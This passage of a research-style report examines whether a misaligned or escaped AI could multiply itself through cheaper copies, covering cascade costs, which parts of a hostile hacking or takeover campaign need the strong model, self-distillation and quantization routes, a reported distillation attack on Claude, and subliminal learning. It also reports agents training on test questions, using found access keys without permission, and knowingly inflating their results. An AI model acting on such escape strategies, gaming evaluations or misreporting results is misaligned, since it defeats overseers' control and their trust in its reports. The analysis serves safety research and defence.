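A cascade needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose the weak model gets a share *p* of tasks right, the checker accepts a share *a* of its wrong answers, and the checker rejects a share *b* of its right ones. Then

escalated share = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pb*

wrong answers accepted = (1 − *p*)*a*

The table uses the same costs as before, with a weak model that is right 80% of the time and, for simplicity, a strong model that is always right.

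| Checker | Escalated | Cost per task | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20% | 5 | 0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers | 10% | 3 | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| Rejects a tenth of the right answers | 28% | 6.6 | 0% |

A checker that accepts bad work makes a system cheaper to run, so the system can look more efficient as its output gets worse. Unnoticed errors also add up over a job with many steps.

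Suvarna and colleagues found that weak models tend to be poor at checking their own work, so a cascade that relies on a weak model's judgement could fail to escalate many of its mistakes. Using the strong model as the checker is safer but saves less compute. If reading and judging an answer takes 10% as much compute as producing one, a task in the first example uses 7 units of compute instead of 5, and the ceiling falls from 5 to about 3.3.

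### Delegation

In delegation, the strong model starts by dividing the job into parts and writing instructions for each one. The weak models do the parts, often at the same time. The strong model then reads the results, redoes or reassigns the failures, and combines the results. The ceiling still applies, but *f* now includes the planning and checking. If planning takes 5% of the compute the strong model would have used alone, checking takes 10%, and the strong model redoes 10% of the work, an AI can gain at most a factor of 4.

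*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) supports giving the strongest model the planning job. On GAIA, the web-research test on which small models did badly alone, well-organised teams of small models matched or beat larger single agents. The results depended more on the planning model's ability than on the size of the models that carried out the subtasks. All the models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so this may not hold for other models.

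Instructions from a large model don't always help a small one, however. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compared instructions written by a large and a small model on 40 tasks. A small agent did no better with the large model's instructions than with the small model's. Running the agent on the large model raised its success rate by 17 to 27 points and cost about three cents more per task.

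The hand-offs can also fail. The small models in *Rethinking Scale* (2026) often got stuck passing work to one another or never delegated. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a system that operates computers through the screen, reports that checking at several stages caught 15 to 20% of errors before they spread. Its planner cost $1 to $5 per complex task when it ran on a frontier reasoning model, so delegation suits jobs large enough to justify this cost.

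### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) makes the best-known argument for using small models by default. It argues that most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as working out what a user wants or filling in a template. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. A developer could record an agent's calls, sort them into types, and train a small model for each type on 10,000 to 100,000 examples.

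The researchers estimated how many calls small models could handle in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in the automation tool Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary computer programs. If all calls use about the same amount of compute, the remaining calls would limit the compute savings to factors of 2.5, 1.7 and 3.3, respectively. The calls reserved for large models included planning, debugging and dealing with unexpected errors. The researchers based these judgements on how the agents work and didn't test them by replacing any calls.

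Belcak and colleagues also responded to likely objections. One is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They replied that developers can train a small model for its particular job, and that an agent breaks its work into pieces too simple for general understanding to matter much. They were less sure about the objection that large shared models are cheaper to run because providers can keep them in steady use, and accepted that this depends on the case. They promised to publish critiques, but NVIDIA's page for them contains only one letter, which is supportive, and a notice about a backlog.

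Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, made a more serious criticism. They argue that comparing models by the cost of each call is misleading, because an agent has to get every step right and failed attempts still use resources. In their example, a weak model gets each step right 95% of the time and a strong one 99%, and the weak one uses a tenth of the energy. On a 20-step task the weak model succeeds 36% of the time and the strong one 82%, which cuts the weak model's advantage from tenfold to about fourfold. The two models use the same energy per completed task when the number of steps is

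*n* = ln(*c*_s / *c*_w) / ln(*r*_s / *r*_w)

where *r* is the chance of getting a step right. With these numbers *n* is about 56, and the strong model is cheaper for anything longer.

Siraj and Barbati then measured the energy use of 15 open-weight models on two artificial agent tasks. When the tasks had 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters needed only a tenth as much energy for each success as one with 27 billion. But when the tasks had 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion parameters needed nearly four times as much energy as one with 8 billion.

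These figures assume that a failed task starts again from the beginning. A cascade that checks every step could avoid this. If a perfect checker caught the 5% of steps that the weak model got wrong and the strong model redid only those, a task would take about 15% as much compute as with the strong model alone, however long it was. Whether small models save compute on long tasks therefore depends heavily on step-by-step checking, which is easy for some work and impossible for other work.

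### What mixed systems have achieved

In October 2026, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues tested a version of the NVIDIA proposal in a working home-automation system, described in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*. The system makes five types of call. Claude Sonnet 5 handled planning and writing code, and small models on a local machine handled the other three. A person judged the results in a real home. The mixed system succeeded on 39 of 43 requests, the same as using Sonnet 5 for everything, at 28% of the price. Using small models for everything succeeded on 35.

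The most expensive calls were fairly easy. In the researchers' separate benchmark, 81% of spending on the strong model went on turning requests into commands for lights and other devices, because each prompt listed every device in the building. A 12-billion-parameter model did this correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 99.1% for Sonnet 5. The best small model was clearly worse only at writing code.

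The saving in compute is smaller, since Kasnesis and colleagues counted the local machine as free. Some small models also failed in ways an automatic check would miss. One acted on 87% of requests for devices the building didn't have, often by switching on a different, real device. Restricting the models to valid device names would have blocked only about a quarter of such mistakes. The researchers used a human judge because agents often started and ran normally while doing the wrong thing.

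*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 4 December 2026) reports the largest recent saving on agent work, a cost reduction of about 14-fold. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical mistakes and tested three budgets on a banking benchmark. One setup sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on tasks that were not used for tuning and counted the full inference cost of each task.

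If prices reflect compute, the ceiling formula implies that a system with that bill used at most 7% of the frontier model's usual compute on escalations. So either very few banking tasks needed a frontier model, or a larger model still well short of the frontier could handle them. The 7% leaves out the developers' time. Adapting the instructions also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which most real work, unlike a benchmark, doesn't provide. An AI population could do the tuning itself, but that would use strong-model compute.

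Narrow jobs allow even larger savings. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha trained a 2-billion-parameter model to recognise text that broke the company's rules on prices and payments. It matched frontier models on 10,000 test examples at about a hundredth of the cost, without passing any to a stronger model. A test that is too easy, however, may show little about routing. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found a gap of only 8 points between a 30-billion-parameter model and a frontier model on its own routing benchmark, and warned that this left little room for routing to show a benefit.

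Coding agents divide their work in a similar way. Claude Code can start helper agents for tasks such as searching a program, and developers can assign a cheaper model to each helper. OpenAI offers a choice of models in its coding tool Codex, and in October 2026 some users of its related Work feature began to get GPT-6.1 Terra with medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol with light effort (OpenAI 2026). Such settings affect which model does the work and the balance between its strength and how long it thinks.

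Engineers at the financial company Revolut use open-weight GLM models on the company's own chips by default and keep frontier services for exceptions, according to *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (Abitbol, 2026). Revolut had found that engineers with limited token budgets saved them for difficult coding and did the surrounding work without AI. Abitbol reports that coding and delivery got much faster after the switch to GLM 5.1, but Revolut's comparison doesn't separate the model's effect from other changes. GLM is a large model, so Revolut's experience is better evidence about replacing frontier services with cheaper large models than about using models that fit on a laptop.

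### Which parts of a hostile campaign would need the strong model

There are no public measurements of escalation in anything like a takeover, so this part is conjecture based on the kinds of work that ordinary agents escalate.

Planning would probably need the strong model but take little of its time. One plan can direct thousands of weak copies, so even a plan that takes a lot of compute adds little per copy. The AI would have good reason to plan with its best model, because a mistake in the plan would affect every copy.

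Novel research would probably need the strong model almost all the time. Weak copies could run experiments or search for relevant papers, but choosing the question and noticing that an approach has failed are hard to divide up or check. If 80% of the compute in a research project had to go to the strong model, weak copies could speed it up by a quarter at most.

**Recovery from failure** is harder to predict. In normal conditions, the weak copies in a hacking campaign might pass few problems to the strong ones, since most attempts on poorly protected servers follow a routine. But suppose 10,000 weak copies all use the same flaw and a software update removes it. They would all fail at about the same time, and 100 strong copies that had easily handled the usual few problems would face 10,000 requests. If the failures had one cause, a single strong copy could work out a new method and send it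 to all the weak copies. But if each company had responded differently, the campaign would slow to the speed of the strong copies. Defenders could therefore weaken a mix of strong and weak copies by varying their systems and changing them often.

Some easy actions might also need the strong model because mistakes would have serious consequences. An AI can retry a failed calculation, but it can't take back a message that alerts the police. The AI would probably want its best model to approve any action that could expose it, even an action that a weak copy would get right 99% of the time.

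The share of work that weak copies have to pass to strong ones could also fall over time. Chen and colleagues suggest storing a strong model's answers and reusing them for similar questions, or training a cheaper model on them. An AI could do the same with each problem its strong copies solved, so it would need them only for new kinds of problem. This would work well in a long campaign against defences that rarely changed, but poorly if people kept adapting.

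### Data on escalation rates

Altman's figures on the GPT-5 router are some of the few public numbers on how often people's work reaches a stronger model, but they count people who used a reasoning model at least once in a day. They don't measure the share of compute that reasoning models used, or how many of the remaining answers a reasoning model would have improved. OpenAI and other companies that run mixed systems probably have much better data in their logs.

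The most useful figure would be the strong model's share of total compute on long, varied work, such as running a software project for several months. If it were 2%, a weak model that used little enough compute could multiply output by up to 50. If it were 30%, the gain couldn't exceed about 3.3, and further cuts in the weak model's compute use would hardly matter. The companies would also have to recheck a random sample of the weak models' accepted work, ideally with human experts, because a low escalation rate may only mean that the checker misses errors.

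A company could track the rate for the same type of work over a year to see whether stored answers and further training reduce it. It could also compare the rate in the weeks before and after a major software update that broke the agents' usual methods.

The rate might still be higher in a conflict than in ordinary work, where nobody is trying to make the agents fail. Researchers could test this in a security exercise by giving a mixed team of agents a fixed number of chip-hours to attack a realistic test network. Human defenders would change the network every few days. The researchers would compare the team's results with those of strong copies alone on the same hardware, and record how much of the strong model's time went on problems it had already solved.

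## Whether an AI could make smaller copies outside its developer's control

An escaped AI that wanted small copies of itself would have to make them or take models that someone else had released. In 2026 the best models can train a small model on a narrow skill without help, but they are much worse than professional teams at giving one broad ability, and they have done poorly at inventing training methods. To make the copies, an escaped AI would also need its own weights or a large supply of its own answers, and it would have to avoid notice. A misaligned AI could avoid most of these difficulties if its developer made the small copies, as developers already routinely do.

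### What the AI would need

An AI with access to its own weights could quantize them. Without the weights, it could still distil itself by collecting its own answers and training a smaller open-weight model on them.

| | Quantizing its own weights | Distilling onto an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights | Its own answers |
| Computing | Very little | Hundreds of GPU-hours or more, plus the cost of writing the answers |
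| Skill | Running published software | Choosing examples, training the student and testing it |
| Time | Hours | Days or weeks |
| Likeliest step to attract notice | Obtaining the weights | Producing and moving a lot of text |

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't meet the first requirement for quantizing themselves, which is access to their own weights. When they work as agents, they read and write text while their weights stay on their developers' servers. This is why the Claude and GPT models in Palisade's test copied an open-weight model instead. Anyone can download an open-weight AI's weights, but the AI would gain little from quantizing them because developers of the largest open models already publish them at about 4 bits per weight.

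Distillation needs more work but not much hardware. Epoch AI's figure of 4 billion tokens for distilling DeepSeek-R1 allows a rough estimate. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over the data with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training reaches 40% of that, the job takes about 530 GPU-hours, or about $1,600 at $3 an hour.

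Writing the examples costs more than training on them. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model in July 2026, so 4 billion tokens would cost $120,000. An AI that could already run 1,000 copies of itself at 35 tokens a second each could write them in about 32 hours.

Distilling a student with these resources wouldn't necessarily make it a good general agent, which usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well. That reinforcement learning is part of post-training, all the work a developer does after pre-training to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant or agent. Nathan Lambert, who runs the research organisation Trillium Labs, said in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs.

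An AI could also train a small model from scratch, though it would rarely need to when base models are free. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Hugo Vergnes, 2026) describes training a 3.8-billion-parameter model in 43 hours on eight rented B200 chips. The model did much better than OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of basic tests, but GPT-2 dates from 2019.

### How well agents train small models

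*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the skill that distillation depends on most. Each agent had ten hours, one H100 and internet access to raise a base model's score as far as it could on one of seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, science, programming and health advice. The base models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The agent received no starter code or training data, and could use any method except training on the test questions or swapping in another model.

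The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1%. Base models often fail to answer in the expected format, and much of the agents' gain came from fixing this fairly simple problem. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models reached 18.1% without any further training, only about 5 points less than they reached after ten hours of training by the best agent.

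The average combines very different results on narrow and broad skills. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Another agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91% on the same test, compared with 84% for the official version. But on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, the models trained by Opus 4.6 averaged 5%, while the official versions averaged 29.2%. The official versions took far more computing to train and had to perform well on many tasks, while each agent could concentrate on one test.

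In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It found a public dataset, removed examples that resembled the test, and started training on 203,000 examples, which was far too slow. After losing more than five hours, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished training. It then fixed an error that stopped the trained model from loading, and trained once more. Gemma's test score rose from 0% to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's tokens cost $4.62. The official versions of the four base models averaged 71.5% on the same test.

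Some agents broke the rules, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. Some also used access keys they had found to generate training data from other models without permission, a small-scale version of unauthorised distillation.

An escaped AI with these abilities would usually do better to download an official small model than to post-train a base model itself. Training its own copies would be worthwhile mainly for a narrow job, or if it wanted them to behave differently from the official model, for instance by not refusing its requests.

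Agents have improved since. Among the models that Rank and colleagues tested, the top Claude score rose from 9.9% for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released two months later, and then to 23.2% for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores of 50.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.8% for GPT-5.5, but on a "Lite" version of the benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures. Terra, which costs half as much per token as Sol, scored 51.5% on the Lite version, so an AI might not need its strongest copies for this work.

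METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a similar improvement when people and models worked together. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. In another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

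None of these tests asked an agent to shrink a model while keeping its general ability.

### Applying a recipe and inventing one

Researchers have published detailed descriptions of distillation and quantization, the standard methods for shrinking a model. An AI would have to adapt these methods to its own case, but not invent new ones.

OpenAI researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol in a short prompt to find suitable training settings for Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, choose the chips, start the post-training run and check that it was working. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol was adapting it to a smaller model rather than designing the training from scratch. Liu thinks the adaptation would otherwise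 have taken two staff researchers about two more weeks.

Sol had the weights, working training software and as many chips as OpenAI allowed. An escaped AI would have none of these unless it stole or rebuilt them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that no GPT-5.6 model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The company Mirendil tested how much of a larger project AI agents could do. According to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, one researcher and a group of agents pre-trained a programming model from scratch in three and a half months, using less than $10 million of computing. The agents did more than 99% of the coding, experiments and debugging, while the researcher chose the direction, checked the results and stepped in at important points. On code from seven projects outside its training data, the model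 came second to Kimi K3 among the base models compared.

Mirendil used no distillation, so the agents had to build a model without a teacher, which is harder. Their success suggests that the engineering would not stop an AI with millions of dollars to spend from making smaller copies of itself. But the agents might not have succeeded without the researcher, and Mirendil says the project was not fully autonomous.

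In an Epoch AI experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

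Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times, it produced 15% of the gain. The method also seemed to be a copy of older ones that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept those that scored best by chance, and their own reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. An AI training copies for its own use would have less reason to fool anyone, so it might avoid this fault, but it would still lack a better method.

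Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only needed to apply its method. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method and got the highest score, though still below the original's. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. A model can therefore know a method and still fail to make it work, at least when the method is recent and delicate. Ordinary distillation is much better documented, and the agents in *PostTrainBench* had few problems with the basic steps of training.

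Results from a contest to train a small language model with as little work as possible are more favourable. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models and measures how much of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record each run closed.

| Model | Gap closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
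| Kimi K3 (open-weight), best run | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight), unfinished | 12.3% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 had closed only about 40% of the gap after its first day, so much of its progress came from working longer. The agents had no internet access, and Prime Intellect reports that none found a fundamentally new method and that every successful ingredient resembled something already in the research literature. That level of ability would probably be enough to adapt a known way of training small copies. Kimi K3's result matters because its weights are public, so an AI based on it would not have to escape anyone's control.

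### Distillation through someone else's service

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, a closed model, without permission, by training their own models on more than 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

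| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating computers | Request data matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its product plans |

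Anthropic noticed the campaigns because the requests didn't look like ordinary use. Many accounts sent huge numbers of very similar prompts, concentrated on a few skills. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

Anthropic has an interest in this story, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that such distillation makes Chinese progress look less dependent on American models than it is. It also published its conclusions without the underlying records. But the scale it reports is plausible. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, some 25 times what it took to distil R1, and cites Lambert's view that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

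The case is evidence that this is feasible, because the companies apparently collected very large amounts of text before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that this gave it "unprecedented visibility". This suggests that Anthropic usually learns of such campaigns later. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

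Anthropic's account is also evidence that large campaigns attract attention. Anthropic noticed and traced even DeepSeek's, which was about 1% of the size of MiniMax's. However, Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found, so we can't tell from its account how many it missed. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1, about five times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. A campaign big enough to make a capable student model could therefore still be much smaller than Moonshot's or MiniMax's.

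Unlike these companies, an AI wouldn't need to buy its own answers if it could save them while it worked, although its developer might notice them being copied out. Four billion tokens are roughly 16 gigabytes of text, about 1% of the size of Kimi K3's weights. The companies had staff, offices and chips, and could train their models openly once they had the data. An escaped AI would have to rent or steal the training hardware too, which would give cloud companies and the police another chance to find it.

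Noticing a campaign is also less useful when an AI is behind it than when a company is. Anthropic could name the companies, close their accounts and share what it knew with the authorities. But if an AI had already trained a student model and copied it to other machines, closing an account wouldn't remove the student.

### When the developer makes the copies

A misaligned AI might not need to make smaller copies itself, because its developer may make them anyway. Anthropic notes in the same post that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The developer has the weights, the chips and an experienced team, and can work openly.

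The GPT-5.6 family gives a sense of how much capability smaller models keep. Agents' Last Exam covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, and ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking a flawed program.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Agents' Last Exam | ExploitBench | PostTrainBench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $30 | 52.7% | 73.5% | 50.3% |
| Terra | $15 | 50.4% | 52.9% | 51.5% |
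| Luna | $6 | 50.3% | 33.2% | 29.6% |

Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol and does nearly as well at professional work, but it scores less than half as high at building exploits and does much worse at training other models. Prices include OpenAI's profit, so the same hardware may not run exactly five times as many copies of Luna as of Sol.

OpenAI made these models widely available at launch. Free users got Terra in its coding and office tools, paying users could choose among all three models, and outside developers could build any of them into their own products. This is close to Karnofsky's expectation that people would pay for the chips and choose to fill them with AI copies.

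Relying on the developer's own small models has large drawbacks for a hostile AI. The developer decides what the models learn and where they run, and it can retrain them or switch them off. They would have to coordinate on servers that the developer monitors while spending most of their time on users' requests. They would be useful to the AI only if they shared its aims, which depends on how the developer trained them.

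The AI might have some influence on that training. Sol's work on Luna shows that developers now let a strong model run much of a smaller one's post-training. How much a misaligned model could change in that role would depend on how closely people checked the settings, the data and the finished model. It could probably change less by adapting an existing recipe than by choosing the training data. OpenAI used Sol's settings for Luna, but that doesn't mean Luna learned from Sol's answers, so Luna may resemble Sol less than a model distilled from Sol would.

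Developers sometimes publish small models as well, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Google with Gemma. Once the weights are public, the developer can't switch the copies off. An escaped AI could use these models without any training, but it would be running someone else's models and would have to direct them through prompts.

### Tests of self-compression

The most useful experiment would give an agent a strong open model such as Kimi K3 as a stand-in for itself, a fixed budget of chips, and the task of producing a smaller "student" model with about 30 billion parameters. In one version the agent would have K3's weights, and in the other only its answers. Using tests that cover many skills and are kept secret from the agent, the researchers would compare its student with one made by a human team on the same budget, and with the best small model available for download.

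The comparison with the downloaded model matters most. If the agent's student were no better than that model, an AI would gain little ability by making its own copies. If the student were clearly better, the supply of good small models would no longer depend on what companies chose to release.

OpenRSI, a group that works with several American universities, is preparing tests on about the right scale. It plans to have agents improve real model-training projects and to score them against the human recipe they started from. One sample task is post-training a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which takes 20,864 H100-hours per run. At the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed, a run would cost $52,000 to $63,000. Repeating it enough times to rule out luck would be expensive, but a large laboratory could afford it.

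To test whether anyone would notice its model being distilled, a developer could hire outsiders to distil it through ordinary accounts, in attempts of several sizes that its security staff didn't know in advance. It could then publish the share of attempts the staff caught and how much text had left before they caught them. Developers could also report how often people had to correct an AI that was post-training a smaller model, and whether that number falls with each release.

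## Whether smaller copies would keep a misaligned model's aims

A misaligned AI that wanted small copies of itself would have to produce a new model that pursues the aims it intends, which its own developers failed to do. How well the aims carry over probably depends on how the AI makes the copies. A quantized copy has nearly the same weights as its parent, so it probably has nearly the same aims. A distilled student learns from text its parent wrote, and it seems to pick up what the text shows but miss much of the rest. An AI could also give narrow orders to small models that don't share its aims, but anyone else who got hold of those models could do the same.

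### The parent's alignment problem

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI might not build successors at all, because they might not share its goals. The usual case for worrying about AI assumes that a capable system with goals will try to improve itself. Salib, a law professor, thinks an AI that understood the dangers of misaligned AI would see that it faces them too. A more capable successor with different goals could push it aside, just as it might push people aside.

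The AI couldn't count on fixing a mistake afterwards because, as Salib explains, a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones and would resist going back. The AI would have to notice the change just before it happened, and Salib doubts that it could unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of reading what a model is doing from its weights and internal activity. On the Lawfare podcast, Salib added that the danger of runaway self-improvement would be lower if AIs understood this risk before they could improve themselves.

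*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superhuman AI, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because a smarter agent can reach almost any goal more easily. An AI that expected its developer to retrain it or switch it off would also have less to lose by changing itself, since its aims would disappear anyway. And if some AIs worried about changed goals and others didn't, the ones that didn't would make the most copies.

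Salib's argument concerns successors that are more capable than their parent, and a small copy is less capable. People struggle to check a model smarter than they are, but a strong model has the advantage when it checks a weaker student. It can read everything the student writes, test it in thousands of invented situations and delete it if it misbehaves. Running another session of the same weights, or the same model on faster chips, hardly changes the aims at all, because neither creates a successor.

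| How the AI gets a cheaper copy | What the copy starts from | What would carry the parent's aims |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizing its own weights | Nearly the same weights | The weights |
| Distilling onto a small model | Another model's weights | The text the parent writes |
| Downloading a small model and instructing it | Another model's weights | Only the instructions |

The closest evidence on quantization comes from customer-service tests by Jang and colleagues, in which 4-bit weights mostly led a model to repeat mistakes it had already made at 16 bits. If quantization affects values the way it affects mistakes, a 4-bit copy should have about the same aims as the original. But the tests measured tool use, not values, and a model could keep its general aims while becoming worse at recognising when they apply. Rounding the weights to 2 bits can leave a small model unable to do almost anything,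 in which case its aims hardly matter.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation can pass on traits that a reader wouldn't find in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with variations:

1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as the wolf.
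2. They had the teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers.
4. They trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without telling it about the animal.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with its default instructions, and in up to 97.9% when the researchers trained and tested it with instructions saying it was ChatGPT. Cloud and colleagues found that number lists could also pass on misalignment.

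They proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and a little training has changed the teacher's by an amount Δ. The student now takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's output on any input. If *J* measures how strongly the output responds to each weight, the two outputs differ by about *J*Δ. With a step size of η, the student's weights change by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives

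Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves closer. This is true whatever the input is about, which is why lists of numbers can have an effect.

The theorem allows a student to move closer to its teacher overall while losing some of a particular trait. Suppose a model's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the student and teacher both start with weights of 0, and training has moved both of the teacher's weights to 1. The student trains on the input (1, −0.5), for which the teacher's output is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the student's weights become 0.05 and −0.025. Its distance from the teacher falls from 1.414 to 1.398, but its second weight has moved away from the teacher's. If a trait depended mostly on the second weight, the student would now have slightly less of it.

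The theorem also requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. Cloud and colleagues saw no subliminal learning when the two came from different base models. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found something similar without a teacher. They changed which animal models named as their favourite by training them on random numbers and skipping those that happened to push against a chosen animal. The numbers that worked best differed from model to model, even among models trained with the same recipe from different random starts.

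Subliminal learning is a poor way for an AI to pass its aims to smaller copies, because a smaller model has fewer weights and so can't start with the same weights as its larger parent. The effect could matter more when a developer trains the next version of a model from the same base, using text that the current version wrote.

Subliminal learning is fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank sets its size. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 adjustable values instead of 17 million. Subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, possibly because the student could then match the numbers in its training data without picking up the preference. It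 also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When the researchers replaced the default prompt from training with one for ChatGPT, the share of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 19.9%, and with no prompt it fell to 12.9%.

Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't publish. So the effect may be more robust in some large commercial models than in the open models that researchers can examine.

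### Traits that ordinary distillation passes on

An AI training its own students in secret wouldn't need hidden signals to pass on its aims. It could write examples that state those aims and show a model acting on them, and the student would learn from these as it does from any other training data. Hidden transmission of traits matters more when a developer distils a model without knowing that it is misaligned.

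The most reassuring result comes from *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a paper from CTGT, which makes AI models for financial work. CTGT trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which avoids or softens answers on topics sensitive to the Chinese government. It then asked matched pairs of questions, such as one about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI models from American companies rated how censored each answer was, from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for 76 pairs on political topics.

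| Model | Sensitive questions | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained on its own corrected answers | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student got better at finance and showed no sign of censorship learned from its teacher, DeepSeek. CTGT has an interest in this result because it sells models trained this way, although it has published its questions, data and models. The design also made the student unlikely to inherit the censorship, because finance problems gave the teacher little occasion to censor anything and the two models had different starting weights. A student trained on DeepSeek's answers to political questions might have inherited it.

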